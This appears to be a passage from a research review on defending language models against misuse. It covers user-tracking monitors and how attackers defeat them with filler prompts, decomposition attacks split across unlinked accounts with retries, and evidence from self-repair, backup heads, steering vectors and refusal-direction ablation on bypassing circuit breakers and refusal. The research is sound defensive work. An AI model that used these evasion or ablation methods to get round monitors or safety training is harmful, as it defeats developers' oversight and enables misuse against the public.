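Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks each user across chats. A simple version checks only the user's most recent prompts, so an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the suspicious ones out of that set. Their improved version scores every prompt and keeps the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. A language model then judges from these together whether the user is pursuing something harmful. With Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for judging single prompts to 0.86 for judging users. With the fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that the task needs a model that can work out how the prompts fit together.

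Every classifier raised considerably more false alarms as the researchers mixed more ordinary prompts in with the attacker's. False alarms are a serious problem here because few users are attackers. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 80% of malicious users while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it flags 80 attackers and 4,995 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. A developer could use such a monitor to choose accounts for closer review, but hardly to block them automatically.

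Tracking also fails if the attacker uses several accounts that the service can't connect. To show why, Sun and colleagues compare two situations. In one, a single attacker sends requests A, B and C from three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, three strangers send the same requests from the same accounts at the same times. The service receives identical data in both, so any rule it applies to that data will make the same decisions, even though only the first situation leads to harm. Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for every signal the service computes from the requests, and they include the model's activations among those signals.

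The service can still use indirect evidence. If ordinary customers who ask for A, B or C tend to have long-standing accounts, three new accounts asking for them look suspicious. Sun and colleagues prove that a useful defense is possible in this case if the attacker follows a fixed plan and can't retry. A useful defense isn't possible if many ordinary customers also have new accounts.

Retries remove most of the remaining protection. Suppose a task needs four parts, and the service randomly blocks each request for a part with probability $b$. The attacker gets all four parts with probability $(1-b)^4$, so cutting the success rate to 50% requires blocking about 16% of these requests, including those from innocent users. If the attacker can try each part twice, the probability of getting all four rises to $(1-b^2)^4$, or about 90% at the same blocking rate.

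To test this with realistic defenses, Sun and colleagues built 91 tasks that models refuse as a whole. The tasks need 365 pieces of functionality, about four each, and they collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. They required defenses to block no more than 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defenses either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks, even one that was given the exact piece each request would supply. On kinds of task new to the defenses, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second. An attacker who learned only from seeing which requests the service blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan.

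These results assume that the attacker can get new accounts freely and that the service can't link them. Sun and colleagues suggest changing those conditions by verifying identities, making new accounts costly or controlling how people use the answers. Each gives the service information or control that it can't get from the text of the requests. But identity checks reduce privacy and access for everyone else, and they don't help if the attacker gets the parts from different companies or runs an open model for some of them.

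### Harm that exists only in aggregate

Some answers are harmful only in combination, and developers may have to decide which of them to provide anyway. Jones and colleagues recommend weighing a capability's benefits against the misuse it could enable, including misuse that combines the model with other available models. For example, a model that explains server logs well can help an attacker prepare data for a weaker model, but it also helps security staff find and repair flaws. The balance can change after release, because each new model creates new combinations.

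This approach doesn't lower any attack success rate. A developer who provides all the harmless parts accepts success rates of roughly the 42.7% to 68.3% that Kothamasu and colleagues measured, at least for tasks that agents can complete in pieces. The alternative is to treat a few parts as harmful in themselves, ideally ones that are hard to get elsewhere and that few innocent people need. Representation-level training could then target those parts. In the bookshop, the manager could stop the assistant from saying who appears in the sequel, but customers looking for more books about their favorite character would have to ask someone else.

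## Can the network produce harmful output by another route?

Even if every attack led into the same harmful states, disabling those states would prevent harmful output only if the model had no other way to write the same answer. Premise 4 of the argument for representation-level training is that it has no other way. Research on interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do, gives a reason to doubt this. When researchers remove a part that clearly helps produce an output, the output often changes less than they expected, because other parts partly compensate.

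A network can lose a component and still produce the same output for several reasons. Later components may compensate by contributing more, which is called self-repair. The information may already have been duplicated in another direction or layer, so nothing else has to change. Or quite different activations may produce the same behavior, and only some of them depend on the missing component.

### Many contributions to one sum

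All of this is possible because each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, through what engineers call residual connections. For one token,

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $z^l$ is the activation after layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention step and $m^l$ is the output of its feed-forward network. After the last layer, the activation is the sum of the token's embedding and every $a^l$ and $m^l$. To get the logit of a possible next token (its score before conversion to a probability), the model rescales this sum and takes a weighted total of its numbers. The logit therefore splits into one contribution from each component, which researchers call the component's direct effect.

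An attention step consists of several attention heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its own output. If a researcher removes one head, its direct effect disappears, but later components also receive a different input and may contribute more or less than before. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

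Suppose component A adds 4 to a token's logit and component B adds 1, for a total of 5. With A removed, B adds 3. The total falls by 2 instead of 4, so the self-repair is $-2-(-4) = 2$, or half of A's effect.

The same number can arise without a backup. In the last row of this table, B never changes, but a third component, C, normally reacts to A by subtracting 2:

| Response to the removal of A | Logit with A | Logit without A | Fall |
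|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B contributes more | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C stops subtracting | 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 | 1 | 2 |

According to the formula, the network has repaired half of A's effect in both of the last two rows, but the middle row is the only one where another component has taken over some of A's work.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts whose correct completion depended on a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. To ablate a layer's attention step or feed-forward network, they replaced its output with its output for a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 such prompts. They measured how far the logit of the model's top answer fell.

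For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggested, even though removing it could also disrupt later layers. In one example, they removed the attention step in layer 18, and the attention step in layer 20 contributed substantially more than before, while the others hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

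The response was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from late feed-forward networks. Like component C in the table, these often lower the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less after an ablation. Their share of the response grew with depth, reaching almost all of it by layer 23. The 70% therefore includes both components that take over the lost work and components that simply lower the answer's logit less.

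In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, the network did not make up for every kind of damage. Ablating the early layers changed the answer a great deal, even though those layers have almost no direct effect on it. This is mildly encouraging for defenses that act early in the network, but the experiments removed one layer's contribution at a time, while circuit breakers change the whole activation.

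### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers. They tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters on ordinary text from the Pile, a large training dataset, and looked mainly at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair.

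The repair was incomplete and inconsistent. When the same head was removed, later components made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject simple summaries such as a fixed percentage for all late heads. McGrath and colleagues' 70% is a poor guide to what would happen on harmful text, because neither group tested it.

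One mechanism turned out to be the rescaling step before the final scores, called LayerNorm. It divides the activation by a number $S$ that is proportional to the activation's length. A head's output usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the activation, so removing it makes the activation shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which makes every remaining contribution larger. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it,

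$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.20$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale has repaired more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as a rough figure, partly because they limited the share for each token to between 0 and 100%.

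The other mechanism is anti-erasure, which works like component C. Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. Some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head contributed, and they cancel less once the head is gone. When the researchers removed one head from Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. The neurons responsible also varied from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. A developer therefore couldn't prevent this kind of repair just by deleting a short list of neurons.

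Both mechanisms can work without a spare component that can do the removed head's job. LayerNorm amplifies whatever is left, so it makes a harmful answer more likely only if the remaining components still favor that answer. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation may put a network into states that no real input produces, and that this may cause some of the self-repair. Self-repair is therefore weaker evidence against premise 4 than the term "Hydra effect" suggests.

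### Backup heads

There are clearer cases of one component taking over from another. Wang and colleagues found the first while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the bookshop, and Ben handed a novel to ..." The right continuation is "Anna," the indirect object, and some attention heads copy that name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, which they named name mover heads, others in later layers began to copy the name. They called those backup name mover heads.

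Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too much on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so it must have some other cause there. They speculate that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss.

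Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backups aren't really a separate kind of head. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even when nothing has been ablated. They also start copying names when researchers give them the activations that the name movers normally read. On this view, an early layer adds a signal that a name is needed, and the first head that can supply the name does so and probably adds a signal that the task is complete. If that head is missing, the first signal remains and a later head can supply the name. The account doesn't fit every component, since some heads that do very basic jobs don't seem to have backups.

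If harmful answers depend on a similar arrangement, a defense that blocks one component that writes the answer would leave the signal in place, and another component could use it. Removing the signal would prevent this. Representation rerouting (RR) is closer to removing the signal because it changes the whole activation that later layers receive. But no one has shown that harmful answers depend on a signal of this kind.

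### Several vectors, one behavior

Alternative routes can also exist in an intact network. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) looked for steering vectors, which change a model's behavior when added to its activations. Without specifying a target behavior, they trained vectors of a fixed length, added at an early layer, to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible.

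They trained 32 such vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using a single harmful request, and constrained them to be orthogonal to one another. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as part of a fictional game, and two others made it actually comply. Random vectors of the same length rarely changed more than the wording of the model's reply, so the few effective vectors point in directions that later layers use.

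At least two orthogonal changes can therefore bypass this model's refusal training. However, vectors that are orthogonal at one layer may still lead to the same state at a later one. For example, if a later layer computes only the sum of two numbers, the orthogonal vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both give 1. If the two harmful vectors lead to the same state before the layers where RR applies its loss, training on that state would cover both. Otherwise, the training text would have to produce both states.

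Mack and Turner judged the vectors mainly by reading the replies and continuing the conversations, and didn't measure how often each vector worked. Their model had ordinary safety training, so the vectors are evidence of several ways around refusal. They don't settle whether a model has several ways to write the harmful answer itself.

### Does refusal have a backup?

Researchers have tested redundancy in safety behavior mostly on refusal, where a backup would help the defender, and their results differ. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B kept refusing after their top safety heads were removed, and attributes this to the rest of the network compensating. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that masking a few heads was enough to bypass a model's safety training. The second paper ranked heads by how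 strongly their outputs pointed along the refusal direction, so the disagreement may come from how each paper chose its heads or from differences between the models.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found attention heads in reasoning models that work against refusal. Ablating 3% of them brought the rate of harmful output below 10%. The paper names self-repair as one limit of ablation alone.

Removing a direction at every layer is a more severe test than removing heads, because it also deletes the signal whenever a later component tries to write it again. Refusal can survive only if the model also encodes it in some other way. In ordinary models it mostly doesn't survive. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeated Arditi and colleagues' ablation on four models, and refusal rates fell from between 92% and 99% to between 2% and 6%. Removing the direction at the last layer alone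 also eliminated refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computed refusal directions at two places, in the model's written reasoning and at the end of the prompt, and removed each in turn. The refusal rates on 487 held-out prompts were:

| Model | Nothing removed | Direction from the end of the prompt removed | Direction from the reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
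| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

The true rates after removal may be even lower, because the paper scored unfinished answers as harmless and so counted them as refusals.

Coalson and Hong (2026) note in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that other researchers had found several directions that can each cause refusal, yet removing one is usually enough to stop it. They conclude that the extra directions don't work as backups, and describe current models as "fail-open," meaning that a partial failure leads to compliance.

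### Building backups through training

Coalson and Hong then trained models to have working backups. In each of ten rounds, their program uses gradients to find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, and adds it to a list. It then removes everything on the list from the activations at all layers and tokens while the model reads harmful requests:

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are orthogonal vectors of length 1 that span the listed directions. The program trains the model to refuse under these conditions while keeping the model's output on harmless requests close to the original model's. To refuse, the model has to encode refusal in a way that isn't yet on the list.

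For comparison, the researchers trained a variant that removes only the newest direction in each round. With Llama-3-8B, both versions learned five directions that noticeably increased refusals when added to the activations of harmless requests. But removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1% with the full method, and from 0% to 97% with the variant. So a model can have several directions that each cause refusal and still almost never refuse attacks once they are removed. Adding a direction to a model's activations therefore doesn't test whether the other directions could replace it.

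The last five directions of the full method were barely active on harmful prompts, which suggests that the model had begun to encode refusal in a form that a search for single directions doesn't capture. Defenders who use such a search to find and remove harmful processes could miss some for the same reason.

The backups also helped against jailbreaks. In Llama-3-8B, GCG weakened each of the first five directions by only 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%, so some of the signal always remained. Across five models and six attacks, the attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% for latent adversarial training (LAT). Chance could explain that difference, but the models also answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for those with LAT. One attack that rewords requests without adapting to the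 model still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma-2-9B.

Coalson and Hong also tested DeepRefusal, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduced. DeepRefusal trains a model to refuse even when a refusal direction is removed at random layers and tokens. It computes that direction once, before training, because directions recomputed during training were unstable. Attacks on DeepRefusal succeeded 3.3% of the time on average, twice the rate for Coalson and Hong's method. This fits their view that a defense should block all the routes already found during the search for a new one, though the two methods differ in other ways.

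A model may have more backup routes to harmful answers than to refusal. Refusal is a narrow behavior learned late in training, while harmful answers draw on abilities learned from vast amounts of text. But Orgad and colleagues greatly reduced harmful output by pruning a tiny share of the weights, so at least some models have few such routes that work until someone fine-tunes them again.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

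A model can also compensate over the course of an answer, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models 38 everyday questions while steering their activations toward an unrelated topic at every token. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right," and returned to the question while the steering continued. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. No response contained a restart in 7,892 trials without steering.

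The researchers compare this with the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate without any sign in the text. To test whether the model was detecting the disturbance in its activations, they gave an unsteered copy the same off-topic openings. The unsteered copy corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, so reading the off-topic text is enough to make the model correct itself.

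It was harder to explain why the steered model stayed on topic after correcting itself. On a relevance scale from 0 to 100, its answers scored 8.7 when it started fresh, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic opening that the researchers supplied, and 54.5 when it continued from its own correction. Having on-topic text already in the answer therefore explains about half of the improvement. The researchers don't know whether the rest comes from the correction's wording or from some internal process that counters the steering.

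Circuit breakers also disturb the activations during an answer. A model that could recover from this might return to a refusal, which would be harmless, or to the answer that the defense had interrupted. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, since McKenzie and colleagues steered only toward irrelevant topics and left harmful ones for future work. They found recovery only within a narrow range of steering strengths, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover. RR's disruption may well be stronger than that range.

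### What training can correct

RR can train against the compensation seen in the Hydra effect, so the effect does not show that RR must fail. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda removed parts of trained models without updating the remaining weights, so any compensation stayed in place. RR updates the weights by gradient descent. If weakening one component makes another restore the original activation on a harmful training example, the cosine similarity and the rerouting loss both rise, and the next training steps push against the second component too.

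In the example with A and B, a single ablation leaves a logit of 3. Training that penalized this logit would continue past that point, because B's contribution would still produce a loss. It would reduce A and B together until little remained. RR penalizes activations instead of logits, but the principle is the same.

Gradient descent can also create new routes, as Coalson and Hong showed for refusal. This happened because their loss rewarded the model for refusing while the old routes were blocked. RR never rewards harmful answers, so it creates no comparable pressure to form new routes to them. The larger danger is that RR leaves existing routes to harmful output unchanged.

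This answer to the objection applies only where the loss can detect the compensation. On Llama-3-8B, RR's second loss is applied at layer 20 of 32, so it can detect compensation in earlier layers, but no loss covers the last 11. In McGrath and colleagues' model, much of the compensation took place in the later layers.

A late layer can restore a harmful answer only if the necessary information reaches it. On harmful text, RR turns the current token's activation away from its old direction, which probably makes the information hard for late layers to use. But attention can also bring in information from earlier tokens. If the earlier conversation looked harmless, training has not pushed the model to change those activations, so late layers may still get some of what they need from them. Researchers could test this by measuring each late layer's direct effect on the words of a harmful answer,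 with and without a successful attack.

The loss also covers only the training text. Rushing and Nanda found that the size of the repair and the neurons behind it vary from prompt to prompt, so an attacker's input may activate a route that no training example does. A route that does appear in training may still be too rare to raise the average loss much. If the cosine is 0.9 on 2% of the harmful tokens and zero on the rest, the average rerouting loss is only 0.018, and training could end with the cosine on that 2% almost unchanged.

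A low loss also doesn't rule out harmful output from activations that look nothing like the original ones. Bailey and colleagues have shown that optimized inputs can produce harmful output with activations that probes don't flag. RR doesn't search for such inputs, and LAT searches only within its bound and at the layers where its adversary acts.

A developer could combine the two approaches by searching for a new route after each round of circuit-breaker training and adding the resulting activations to the next round, while keeping the earlier harmful text in the training set. The collapse of Coalson and Hong's variant suggests that keeping this text is important. Each round would make the remaining routes harder to find, but a failed search wouldn't prove that none remain.
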